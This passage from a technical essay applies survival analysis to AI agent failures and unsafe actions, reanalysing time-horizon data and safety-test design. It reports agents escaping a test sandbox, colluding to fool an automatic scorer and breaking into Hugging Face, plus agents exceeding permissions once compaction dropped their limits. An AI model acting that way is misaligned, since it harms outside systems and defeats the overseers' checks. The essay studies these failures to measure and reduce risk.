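The pooled hazard is an average of 6% and 1%, weighted by how many episodes of each kind remain. It falls because the high-risk episodes drop out faster, even though each episode's own hazard stays constant. An analyst who saw only the totals and drew a Weibull curve through the survival figures at steps 25 and 100 would get a shape parameter k of 0.6.

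Vaupel and Yashin give the example of former prisoners, who become less likely to reoffend the longer they have been out. Each person's hazard may be falling, but a mixture of "the reformed and the incorrigible", with a constant hazard in each group, would produce the same decline.

Selection can also hide a rising hazard. Vaupel and Yashin describe a population of two groups, one with a constant hazard and the other with a rising one. The pooled hazard first falls and then rises. Anyone who stopped observing early would see only the fall, even though neither group's hazard was falling.

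Real populations rarely divide neatly into two groups. In *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979) instead gave each individual a separate level of what they called frailty, as in the earlier example of the agent with beta-distributed risks.

The pooled hazard is still the right forecast for some purposes. After 50 safe steps, a randomly chosen episode from the table has a 2.2% chance of turning unsafe at the next step, whether or not the hazard falls within each episode. The cause matters when someone changes how the agent works. Suppose a company splits a 100-step job into four episodes of 25 steps. If the hazard falls within each episode, every restart brings back the dangerous early steps, so the total risk goes up. If the hazard is constant and depends only on the task, restarting makes no difference, because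 an ambiguous instruction is still ambiguous after a restart. Vaupel and Yashin warn that policies based on pooled patterns can fail in this way when they depend on how individuals respond.

### From a half-life to a falling hazard

Ord proposed in 2025 that the hazard of task failure is constant. Ord suggested that a long task is a chain of subtasks, all of which the agent has to get right, and the hazard is constant if the risk in each subtask is proportional to its length. Ord drew the resulting exponential curve over METR's results and judged that, with one parameter instead of two, it fitted about as well as METR's own curve, better for some agents and worse for others. Ord did not compare the two fits formally.

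METR's own curve is called log-logistic:

S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here S(t) is the agent's success rate on tasks that take a human t minutes, h is the time horizon, and the slope β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Ord found that humans did not fit the constant-hazard model. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, which would imply about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual success rate there was above 20%. Ord thought people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the graph might combine people of different ability. A footnote added that something similar could happen with agents, because if some tasks are harder per minute than others, averaging over them makes the hazard seem to fall even if it is constant on each task.

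Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves, which allow the hazard to change over time, to METR's data. The fitted shape k was below 1 for every model, meaning that the fitted hazard fell over time. It was between about 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. More capable models had lower hazards overall, but their k was no lower than that of weaker models. Hamilton took the falling hazard as reassuring evidence that agents overcome problems as they work, and suggested that humans do so better.

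Ord changed position the next month. A Weibull curve includes the constant hazard as a special case, so it always fits at least as well, and a better fit alone would not have been decisive. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. Ord put its typical value at about 0.6, the bottom of Hamilton's range for leading models. The revision raises the expected success rate on very long tasks and lowers it on short ones:

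| Task length | Success rate with a constant hazard | Success rate with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the time horizon | 93% | 84% |
| The time horizon | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the time horizon | 6% | 20% |

The gap is much larger at high reliability. If an agent has a time horizon of ten hours, a constant hazard implies it can do tasks of almost nine minutes with 99% reliability. With k = 0.6, the limit is about half a minute.

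The data don't show which of these curves to use. In Hamilton's comparison, the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the log-logistic curve for another seven. In a March research note, METR (2026) tested how well each alternative predicted results on a family of similar tasks that had been left out of the fit. The Weibull curve did about as well as METR's usual one, and a log-logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best. The curves are nearly the same around the 50% point but far apart at the extremes. Ord notes that the 99% horizon is one twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the log-logistic one. Hamilton estimates that detecting the difference at failure rates of around 0.01% would take at least 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

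But even a perfect fit would describe how success varies between tasks, not when an agent fails within one. Hamilton acknowledges that human time and difficulty are almost impossible to separate in these data. A two-hour task is usually harder than a ten-minute one, and METR's set doesn't include the same task at two different lengths. METR (2026) had also cautioned in January that a time horizon isn't the length of time an agent can work independently.

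Reading a success curve as a hazard can lead to strange conclusions. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve than METR's, and found that difficulty for the AI systems barely increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. This probably means only that METR's 30-minute tasks aren't much harder for AI than its 2-minute ones. If the curve showed how the hazard changes within a task, agents would almost never fail between minute 2 and minute 30 and would then start failing again.

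### Why one success curve isn't enough

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, turns Ord's footnote into a proof. The proof uses a frailty model, in which every task has a frailty Z that makes it harder or easier for a given agent. The agent's chance of completing a task that takes a human t minutes is

p = e^(−Z(t/s)ᵏ)

In this formula k describes the shape of the hazard within a task, whereas Hamilton's k describes the shape of the pooled curve. Zhao assumes that frailties vary in the same way at every task length. The success curve S(t) is then the average of p over all tasks of length t.

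Zhao shows that a log-logistic curve with slope β can come from any within-task shape k of at least β. In the simplest case, k equals β and the frailties follow an exponential distribution, with many easy tasks and progressively fewer hard ones. The average is then exactly METR's curve. If k is higher, success on each task falls more steeply as the task gets longer, but greater differences between tasks can flatten the average back into the same curve. A wide enough spread of frailties can therefore hide a hazard that rises steeply within every task.

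In this model, k cannot be below β. On very short tasks, the chance of failure is roughly Z(t/s)ᵏ for a task with frailty Z, and the pooled failure rate is roughly (t/h)ᵝ. If k were below β, the pooled rate would shrink faster as tasks get shorter than the rate for every individual task with any risk, which is impossible because the pooled rate is an average of those rates.

A slope of 0.8 is therefore compatible with a falling hazard (k = 0.8), a constant one (k = 1) and a rising one (k = 2). A slope above 1 would rule out the falling and constant hazards. An agent's slope β is at most 1 exactly when its 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is almost exactly on this border, with the 80% horizon of 15 minutes and 50% horizon of 59 minutes mentioned earlier.

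The same reasoning applies to Hamilton's curves. A pooled Weibull shape of 0.6 shows only that the within-task shape is at least 0.6. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard but let the frailties vary. A Weibull fit to the pooled results gave a shape of 0.53, which is lower than Hamilton's figures for leading models.

Hamilton's and Ord's estimates may still predict well how often an agent will succeed on a random task of a given length, but they don't establish that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. The comparison with humans has the same weakness, since the human k of 0.37 could partly reflect larger differences between people or between the tasks they attempted.

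### What a second run adds

Suppose an agent completes half of the tasks of a certain length. It may have a 50% chance on each task, or it may always complete half of them and always fail the rest. With one run per task, the two cases look identical. With two runs per task, both runs succeed on 25% of tasks in the first case and on 50% in the second. Repeated runs show how much the tasks differ, which the success curve does not.

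In the frailty model, the chance that two independent runs of the same task both succeed is p², or e^(−2Z(t/s)ᵏ). The 2 doubles the cumulative hazard, and making the task 2^(1/k) times as long would do the same. This is true for every task, whatever its frailty, so it is also true of the average:

m₂(t) = S(2^(1/k) · t)

where m₂(t) is the share of tasks of length t on which both runs succeed. With a constant hazard, succeeding twice is exactly as hard as succeeding once on a task that is twice as long. If k is 2, the equivalent task is only 1.41 times as long, and if k is 0.8, it is 2.38 times as long.

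At the time horizon, the formula for a log-logistic curve becomes 1/(1 + 2^(β/k)). With β = 0.8, it gives:

| Within-task shape k | Hazard within a task | One run succeeds | Two runs both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | falling | 50% | 33.3% |
| 1 | constant | 50% | 36.5% |
| 2 | rising | 50% | 43.1% |

More agreement between runs points to a rising hazard because it means that the tasks differ more. Larger differences flatten the pooled curve more, so the hazard within each task must be rising more steeply than that curve suggests.

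The differences in the last column are small. With 100 tasks of this length and two runs of each, the standard error would be about five percentage points, too large to reliably distinguish k = 1 from k = 2. Zhao therefore combines tasks of all lengths.

METR's runs agree more often than one would expect if an agent's chance of success depended only on how long the task takes a human. METR typically runs each model on each task several times, and Nguyen and Fithian found that the runs all succeeded or all failed for 83% of model-task pairs. If the runs were independent and every task of the same length were equally hard for a given model, the figure would be about 60%.

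### The reanalysis of METR's data

Zhao applied the method to both of METR's public releases, TH1.0 and TH1.1. They contain 170 and 228 tasks and share 155, so the second release is not an independent check on the first. Zhao estimated 1/k for each model. The hazard falls within a task when 1/k is above 1 and rises when it is below 1.

None of the more than 600 combinations of model and method that counted as formal evidence had a 95% interval for 1/k entirely above 1. Zhao therefore found no evidence of a falling hazard, but says that this isn't evidence against one. These analyses reuse the same data many times, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent results would be.

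For frontier models, which Zhao defines as those with a time horizon of at least 100 minutes, many intervals were entirely below 1:

| Runs or tasks included | TH1.0: models with a rising hazard | TH1.1: models with a rising hazard |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
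| Only tasks with estimated human times | – | 0 of 6 |

The TH1.0 estimates imply high values of k, about 2.2 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.1 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, though the interval for the latter runs from 1.7 to 26. With a k of 4, the hazard would grow with the cube of time, so an agent's hazard at minute 100 would be 1,000 times its hazard at minute 10. It is hard to believe that an agent's hazard rises this steeply while it works. It seems more likely that difficulty grows faster than human time from one task to the next.

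For two of the five models, o3 and GPT-5, the success curve alone suggests a rising hazard. Their slopes in TH1.0 were 1.07 and 1.11, and in the frailty model any β above 1 requires a k above 1. But Zhao gives no intervals for these slopes, and both are close to 1.

Zhao also cites Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who analyzed the same data and found that the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time is 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary time horizon. In Zhao's model, that ratio corresponds to a k of about 1.6, which supports the same conclusion.

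The TH1.1 result depends on where the human times came from. METR timed people on some tasks and asked researchers or experts to estimate the rest. Across all the models Zhao could analyse, the median 1/k was 0.66 with all tasks, 0.78 with only the tasks that had measured times, and 0.98, a nearly constant hazard, with only the tasks that had estimated times.

The figure for all tasks is oddly lower than the figure for either part. This may be partly because the sets of models differ, since only 13 of the 20 had enough tasks with estimated times. Zhao also shows that combining two kinds of task can distort the estimate in either direction if their proportions change with task length, as they do in TH1.1. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. Part of the apparent rise in the hazard could therefore come from the changing mix of tasks.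 Zhao lists this as a possible explanation but doesn't test it.

Errors in the human times are a less likely explanation. The errors are large. METR calculates that 80% of the estimated times are within a factor of four of the true length. But Zhao considers two standard kinds of random error, and neither would create a false rise in the hazard. One makes a real rise harder to detect, and the other leaves the estimate of k unchanged.

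### What the result assumes

Zhao's method requires that the runs of a task be independent once the task's difficulty is fixed. If METR started four runs of a task on the same afternoon and a slow server made all four fail, their agreement would look like evidence that the task is hard, and the estimate of k would be too high. Comparing only runs from different batches, started well apart in time, avoids this problem, and all five TH1.0 models still had a rising hazard in that comparison.

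Correlation between runs could explain the results only if it were strong. To bring the frontier models' estimates to a constant hazard, the correlation remaining after accounting for difficulty would have to be between 0.57 and 0.77 in TH1.0, and between 0.26 and 0.65 in TH1.1. Zhao tested for extra correlation within batches and found none, but the test would usually miss a correlation of 0.1. For the frontier models in TH1.0, the test was too imprecise to rule out even correlations as large as those required, so Zhao relies on runs from different batches for that case.

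Another assumption, which Zhao calls the prefix assumption, is that a long task behaves like a short one continued. It would fail if, for example, four-hour tasks required a design decision that shorter ones didn't. An agent might make the wrong decision within ten minutes and spend the rest of the episode building on it. The four-hour tasks would then have a high failure rate, and the estimated k could exceed 1, even though the hazard was highest near the start. The prefix assumption can't be tested with METR's data because each task has only one length.

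The estimate also relies on the success curve being log-logistic. Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, which is a reason to doubt this. Excluding tasks shorter than eight minutes removes part of that stretch, and with all pairs of runs, the estimated hazard still rose for four of the five frontier models in TH1.0 and nine of the ten in TH1.1. But when Zhao allowed the success curve to take any decreasing shape, every interval for 1/k included 1, so the data were compatible with a constant hazard for every model.

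Zhao, the sole author, states that AI assistants did much of the derivation and wrote the code, and that Zhao then checked the results. The two-run formula can be verified in one line, but the reanalysis has many more steps, so repeating it independently would be valuable, especially for TH1.0.

The argument that one success curve can't establish a falling hazard is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the hazard rises. Nobody can yet tell from METR's data whether an agent that has worked for an hour is more or less likely to make a fatal mistake in the next minute than one that has just started.

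### Repeating the same scenario

Safety tests that run each scenario only once have the same problem. Suppose a developer runs an agent through 100 different scenarios of 100 steps each. Ten episodes turn unsafe in the first 50 steps, and 5 of the remaining 90 do so in the next 50. The risk per half has fallen from 10% to 5.6%, for which there are at least two explanations:

- Twenty scenarios are risky, with a 50% chance of an unsafe action in each half, and the other 80 carry no risk.
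- All 100 scenarios are equally risky, and the hazard falls during each episode.

Running every scenario 20 times would distinguish the two explanations. If only 20 of the 100 scenarios are risky, each of those will turn unsafe in about 15 of its 20 runs, and the other 80 never will. If all the scenarios are equally risky, each will turn unsafe in about three of its 20 runs.

The developer can also use Zhao's two-run comparison, which doesn't need the Weibull formula. If the hazard never rises, two runs of 50 steps carry at least as much risk as one run of 100 steps.

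| Explanation | Two runs of a scenario both stay safe for 50 steps | One run stays safe for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20 risky scenarios, constant hazard | 85% | 85% |
| All scenarios alike, falling hazard | 81% | 85% |

Both explanations give the same 85% in the last column. The share of pairs that stay safe is also 85% if the hazard is constant, and lower if the hazard falls. If the share were above 85% by more than chance can explain, the hazard would have to rise in at least some scenarios.

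This comparison is more reliable in a safety test than in METR's data. The test measures time in steps, so nobody has to estimate how long a task takes a human, and the second 50 steps continue the first 50. For task failure, Zhao recommends a similar design, with repeated runs of the same task at several lengths, each version containing the shorter ones.

However, the scenarios have to last long enough. If many episodes finish before step 100, the developer has to treat completion as a competing event. Running all the repeats at the same time could also make them correlated, as the slow server did in the earlier example.

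Running the same scenario every time doesn't remove selection completely. An agent's choices are partly random, so it might adopt a careless plan at step 3 in some runs and a cautious one in others. The careless runs would drop out first, and the hazard for that scenario would fall even though neither plan became safer with time. To check for this, the developer could save the state of several runs that have had no unsafe action by step 50 and continue each of them many times. If nearly all the unsafe actions come from a few of the saved states, the runs already differed in risk by step 50.

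Differences between tasks matter in practice, at least for ordinary mistakes. They accounted for more than half of the correlation between steps that Lin and colleagues measured in the household simulation.

If a developer can do only 2,000 runs, running 2,000 different scenarios once each will generally estimate the average risk more precisely than running 100 scenarios 20 times each. But with one run per scenario, the developer can't tell whether a falling hazard came from the agent or from the choice of scenarios. Running 1,000 scenarios twice each may be a reasonable compromise, since two runs per scenario are enough for Zhao's comparison.

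## What makes the hazard change within an episode?

Something that happens during an episode can make the agent more or less likely to do harm from then on. The agent may be misled by its own earlier mistake, lose track of a rule, or find out that its task is impossible. It may also notice the danger and stop. To show that one of these factors changes the hazard, researchers have to vary that factor and hold everything else constant. They have done this for mistakes, where the event measured was a wrong answer, and for lost rules, where it was an unauthorised action. The evidence on impossible tasks comes mainly from a real incident, which had no control group.

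### Mistakes in the agent's own history

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested language models on a simple task. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each word a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model receives one word and adds its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect at the first turn. But within 15 turns, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven models in this experiment, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

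Accuracy also fell from turn to turn. A model got credit for adding the next number correctly to whatever total it had, so one wrong total didn't make all the later ones count as wrong. The conversation might have become too long for the models, or their earlier errors might have caused new ones.

To find out which, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with their own, keeping the history the same length but varying the share of wrong answers. With no errors in the history, smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length does matter, but models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell, even for those large models. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to continue a text plausibly will tend to continue a text full of errors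 with another error.

Models that reason before they answer didn't have this problem. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training rewards correct answers, which may weaken their tendency to continue a pattern of errors. They also work out each turn without referring to their previous answers. Agents built on reasoning models may therefore be less prone to self-conditioning. But reasoning this way doesn't undo the mistakes that remain in files an agent has edited.

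Self-conditioning can't raise the hazard of a first mistake, because the agent has no earlier mistakes in its history. The result with the error-free history is the relevant one for that hazard. Self-conditioning could raise the hazard of an unsafe action, since harmless mistakes may come first, but this experiment can't show that because the worst thing the models could do was get a sum wrong.

The evidence for more realistic tasks is only observational. Sinha and colleagues estimate from published annotations of failed runs that agents kept repeating or building on their mistakes in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that require tools), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld, the household simulation described earlier. But an agent can also fail repeatedly because the task is too hard for it. When Lin and colleagues compared repeated attempts at the same ALFWorld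 games, the link between earlier and later mistakes ranged from very weak to moderate, depending on what counted as a mistake.

### Falling accuracy and the hazard

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, claims that the hazard of an error accelerates during a trajectory. The study covers 10,664 trajectories from nine models, all now old or small, and counts wrong steps and failed tasks as events. In the longer trajectories, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third.

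These figures don't show that the hazard rises, because they include the steps after the first error, and Mittal also finds that agents rarely recover. Suppose an agent has a constant 2% chance of making its first error at each step and gets every later step wrong. Over 30 steps, its average accuracy would still fall from 90% in the first ten to 60% in the last ten.

The paper's forecasts also don't match its average reliability of 0.61 per step. Mittal's formula raises reliability to the power of the number of steps, which would give an expected success rate of about 2% for 8 steps and practically zero for 100, but the paper reports 42% and 24%. The published numbers would make sense if they were averages of separate forecasts for each model and task. In that case, the implied pooled hazard falls from about 10% per step over the first 8 steps to 0.3% per step between steps 30 and 100, presumably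 because the less reliable combinations of model and task fail first.

One of the experiments provides some support for a rising hazard. The agent has to follow a hidden chain of links, using a tool to discover each one. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded on 87% of chains with 8 links, so a constant hazard would predict 76% for 16 links, but it succeeded on only 13%. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B also did worse than predicted. All the success rates are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests 15 attempts per length, so the individual figures are rough. Qwen2.5-7B even did better on 16 links than on 4, but chance can hardly explain Qwen2.5-72B's drop from 87% to 13%.

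Mittal also tested shortening the history that the agent sees, and this made things worse. Each time the number of steps doubled, the odds of success fell by about 36% with the full history and by about 50% with a shortened one. Mittal thinks that shortening the history removed earlier reasoning that the agents still needed. Sinha and colleagues found the opposite for one of their models, Gemma3 12B, which added up numbers more accurately when it saw only the most recent turns. Their task requires only the latest total from the past, so dropping old turns removes errors without losing information the model needs.

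### Rules that drop out of the context

When an agent works for a long time, its history can outgrow the amount of text the model can take in. The software then often replaces the older part with a summary, a process developers call compaction. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) examines what happens when the summary omits a limit on what the agent may do. In one scenario, an agent must restore a production service. The summary includes the option to roll the service back to an earlier version, but not the requirement to wait for the release owner's approval.

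The event is an observable effect outside the agent's permissions, which is much closer to harm than a wrong sum. No agent overstepped its limits when the compaction summary kept them, but 87% of episodes ended in a violation when the summary left them out. The violations therefore resulted from the missing limits, not from compaction itself.

A larger experiment varied two conditions independently, whether the limits had become degraded and whether an unsafe action was available. Bouke gives the violation rates, from 1,200 trajectories:

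| | No unsafe action available | Unsafe action available |
|---|---|---|
| Limits intact | 0% | 9.3% |
| Limits degraded | 0% | 55% |

The zeros in the first column occur because the agent had no way to commit a violation, so the useful comparison is between 9.3% and 55%. In ten further high-risk domains, the rate was 62% with degraded limits and fell to zero when the original limits were restored in the same tasks. This is strong evidence that losing the limits caused the violations, at least in these scenarios.

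Limits on what an agent may do are easy to lose because they don't advance the task. A summary of the agent's goal and progress can look complete without them. In *The Missing Boundary*, the agent still pursues the right goal but has lost the limits on how it may do so. This differs from goal drift, in which an agent gradually stops pursuing its original goal.

If a summary drops a limit at step 200, the hazard jumps at the next step where the agent could break it. The 87% is a rate for whole episodes in which the limit was certain to be missing, so it can't be used as the hazard at that step. The real risk also depends on how often summaries lose limits, which the experiment wasn't designed to measure. If each compaction had a 5% chance of losing a particular limit for good, that limit would be gone in about 40% of episodes after ten compactions. Episodes too short to need compaction don't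 have this risk.

Agents can also break a rule that compaction hasn't removed from the conversation. Shen and colleagues' agents sometimes did so when the current task didn't repeat the rule. The software might address both problems by copying the rules word for word into every summary and repeating them before any step that could break them.

### Impossible tasks

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, on a set of tasks called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but many found a way to exchange messages, and some got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that, of the tens of thousands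 of agents OpenAI launched, about 1,200 used an improvised message board and about 700 of those joined the attack.

According to METR, the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. In ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program, but the test's designers accidentally included some flaws that can't be exploited. The agent that started the main message board had concluded that its flaw was one of these, and in its first message it asked other agents for ideas. Agents then worked together on ways to fool the automatic scorer, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face apparently hoped to learn how the scorer worked.

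OpenAI's technical report on the incident (2026) supports the link with impossible tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Bouke calculates from this that an unsolved task was 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one:

(0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47

For example, if agents discussed 100 tasks, 93 of the 198 unsolved tasks came up (47%) and 7 of the 700 solved ones (1%).

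As Bouke points out, the 47 is a ratio between tasks, not a hazard ratio. It doesn't show when in an episode the agents turned to the board, or how many were still working at that point. An agent with an impossible task can't finish, so it works for longer and has more chances to go out of bounds. Suppose the hazard is 0.1% per step whether or not a task is possible, but agents finish possible tasks in 50 steps and work on impossible ones for 1,000. Their risks would be 4.9% and 63%, a ratio of 13 even though the hazard is the same. Agents with unsolved tasks also had more reason to ask for help, and some of the 198 tasks may be very hard but not impossible.

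The same problem affects OpenAI's finding that agents were more likely to use the board when allowed to reason for longer. As Bouke reads OpenAI's chart, participation was about zero at the three lowest of seven reasoning settings and rose to about 7% at the highest. These are risks for whole episodes, and they would rise with more reasoning even if the hazard were constant. The study of reasoning effort mentioned earlier found no unauthorised tool calls with either little or maximum reasoning. But its tasks could be completed and its software blocked the forbidden tools, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding.

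The evidence that the hazard really rises comes mostly from the order of events within episodes. OpenAI describes an earlier training run in which an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from files it couldn't reach. The agent searched for a solution for a long time, then tried to get around the block on internet access. An agent that could do its task would have had no reason to try this. In six of the 22 incidents that Bouke collected, the task was impossible within the agent's permissions, but the reports on nine others don't make clear whether it was possible. A collection of incidents also can't show how many agents faced an impossible task and did nothing wrong.

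Agents probably run into blocked actions often. In one study that Bouke cites, they did so in 33% of 2,051 trials under a strict permission policy. Many of them then carried on until they ran out of time or gave a wrong answer. They failed the task, which is much less serious than breaking into another company's systems.

### What other agents do

Most of the 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack joined after others had started it. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that over 90% took part. The share of agents involved rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours of one agent's breakthrough. An event in one agent's episode had sharply raised the hazard for all the others.

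The 700 agents are statistically closer to a single event with 700 participants than to 700 independent unsafe episodes. Treating them as independent would make the estimated hazard look far more precise than it is. Testing the same agents one at a time would also miss this source of risk.

The agents' remaining budgets also seem to have mattered. Some agents looked for others about to run out of budget and persuaded them to try experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that the rest could learn how to cheat. This is anecdotal evidence that the hazard can depend on the remaining budget, whereas Bouke's formula for a safe budget assumes that it doesn't.

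OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards it uses in its products. In its preliminary experiments, the agents' tendency to compromise outside systems fell by more than 99% when they ran with the instructions and software of Codex, OpenAI's coding product. The rates in the incident therefore don't apply to ordinary use. The same causes could still be present there, since users also give agents tasks that turn out to be impossible.

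### Agents that stopped

Of Bouke's 22 incident reports, 13 describe an agent that carried on when it should have stopped, and five don't mention stopping. Only a few describe an agent that stopped. In a May 2026 test, Google's Gemini broke into three real systems and stopped each time once it recognised that the target was real. An Anthropic research model ended its attack when it realised that the machine it had broken into was unrelated to its task.

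In all of these cases the agent stopped after its first unsafe action. A survival analysis would rightly count each as an unsafe episode, since the break-in had already happened. Stopping at that point can only limit the damage. To measure this benefit, an analyst would have to keep following the episode after the first unsafe action.

One agent in the Hugging Face incident stopped earlier, staying out of the attack after it saw what the others were doing and decided that it was malicious. Another took part but chose not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because it thought doing so would be unethical. METR found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task but that this very rarely stopped them, so recognising that a target is real or off limits is evidently not enough to make an agent stop. Gemini may have stopped because it had at first mistaken real systems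 for part of the test, whereas many of OpenAI's agents knew what they were attacking.

These cases can't show how often agents stop in time, because an agent that stops before doing harm rarely gives anyone a reason to write an incident report. Tests give a better idea. FeasiGen, a benchmark Bouke cites, removes a tool the task requires and checks whether the agent gives up. Across nine models and 1,036 such tasks, agents wrongly carried on in 23.5% to 73.9% of cases, depending on the model. The best experimental evidence that stopping can be encouraged is still from ImpossibleBench, where GPT-5 cheated far less often once it could flag a task for a person.

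### A model with three states

A simple model can show how such causes shape the hazard. At any step an episode is clean, contaminated or failed, where "failed" can mean either that the task has failed or that the agent has taken its first unsafe action. Every episode starts clean. At each step, a clean episode becomes contaminated with probability q, for example because the agent makes a mistake that it will build on or loses track of a rule. A contaminated episode fails with probability b at each step and becomes clean again with probability r. For simplicity, a clean episode can't fail directly.

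Let cₜ be the share of surviving episodes that are contaminated after t steps. Only these can fail at the next step, so the hazard is

hₜ₊₁ = b·cₜ

All episodes start clean, so c₀ is zero and the hazard at step 1 is zero. After that, the share changes according to

cₜ₊₁ = [q(1 − cₜ) + (1 − b − r)cₜ] / (1 − b·cₜ)

The top of the fraction adds the newly contaminated episodes to those that stay contaminated, and the bottom leaves out the ones that have just failed. With q = 0.03 and b = 0.05, the share is 3% after one step, which makes the hazard at step 2 equal to 0.05 × 3%, or 0.15%. It continues as follows:

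| Step | Hazard without recovery | Hazard with r = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.45% |
| 50 | 2.4% | 0.46% |
| 100 | 2.8% | 0.46% |
| Long run | 3.0% | 0.46% |

In both columns, the hazard rises and then levels off. Without recovery, it keeps rising for a long time because a growing share of the surviving episodes is contaminated. That share levels off at 60% because contaminated episodes also fail and drop out. An episode that has been safe for 100 steps is therefore more likely to fail at its next step than one that has just begun. The reverse happens when risky episodes drop out early.

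Recovery greatly improves survival. Without it, 11% of episodes survive 100 steps. If a contaminated episode has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, 64% survive, even with the same chance of contamination. This is because only one contamination in six then leads to failure (0.05/0.30), whereas every contaminated episode eventually fails if it can't recover. Without recovery, halving the chance of contamination (q) would raise survival to only 31%, and halving the chance that a contaminated episode fails at each step (b) would raise it to 24%.

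An agent could also stop when it is contaminated. If, while contaminated, it had a 25% chance of stopping at each step and never recovered, 16% of episodes would fail by step 100, compared with 36% in the version with recovery. But the agent would have stopped in 79% of episodes, leaving the task unfinished. Stopping is safer here because it ends the episode, while an agent that recovers can become contaminated again.

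A recovery rate of 25% per step may be optimistic. Sinha and colleagues tried to help models recover from errors by telling them to recheck their running total at every turn. Gemma3 models did better at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

An agent can also recover by going back to a saved state. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* estimates that restoring the agent's own state from just before the error would have been enough to recover in 35 of 95 failed runs. In 56 of the 95, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again after the restore. No agent in these runs fully removed its error, but the recovery rate isn't necessarily zero, because the sample excluded runs in which an agent recovered and succeeded.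 To estimate the recovery rate, r, researchers would also have to find the errors in successful runs.

A rising hazard in a log doesn't prove that agents become contaminated in this way, because it can also appear when analysts record errors only once they become visible. The recorded hazard then follows the no-recovery version of the same formula, with q as the chance of making the error and b as the chance that it shows. The right response depends on which explanation is correct, because a contaminated agent hasn't yet done anything unsafe and there is still time to correct or stop it, whereas an error that hasn't yet become visible has already done its harm.

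## What can be claimed when no unsafe action was seen?

Fitting a hazard model requires at least a few unsafe actions. If an agent completes 300 test episodes without one, the Kaplan-Meier curve stays at 100% and the estimated hazard is zero at every step. The true risk is probably not zero, but the result still limits how high it can plausibly be.

### The rule of three

Suppose each episode has a risk p of turning unsafe and the episodes are independent of each other. Then n episodes all stay safe with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300 this is 4.9%, so an agent with a risk of 1% or more would probably have done something unsafe during the test. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result has a probability of exactly 5%:

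(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If no unsafe action is seen in n independent episodes, the 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of an unsafe episode is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. The limit is 1% after 300 safe episodes and 0.1% after 3,000. A single unsafe episode among the 300 would raise the 1% limit to about 1.6%.

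The 95% means that a system with a risk above 1% would have had at most a 5% chance of producing such a clean record, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains for self-driving cars. It is not the probability that the risk is below 1%. Calculating that also requires knowing how probable a low risk was before the test.

The limit applies only to episodes of the tested length, on tasks like the tested ones, and it assumes that the grader catches every unsafe action. If the grader misses half of the unsafe actions, the limit doubles to 2%. The limit also assumes that the episodes are independent. Suppose the 300 episodes are 30 runs of each of ten scenarios, and the outcome depends entirely on the scenario. The developer then has only ten independent observations, and the limit on the average risk rises to 26%.

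Even a very large test may not rule out a lot of harm. If a simulation the size of OpenAI's, with 54,000 coding tasks, showed no unsafe action of a given kind, the upper limit on its rate would be about one in 18,000. A company running a million episodes a day could still have about 56 unsafe ones daily.

### Dividing by the number of steps

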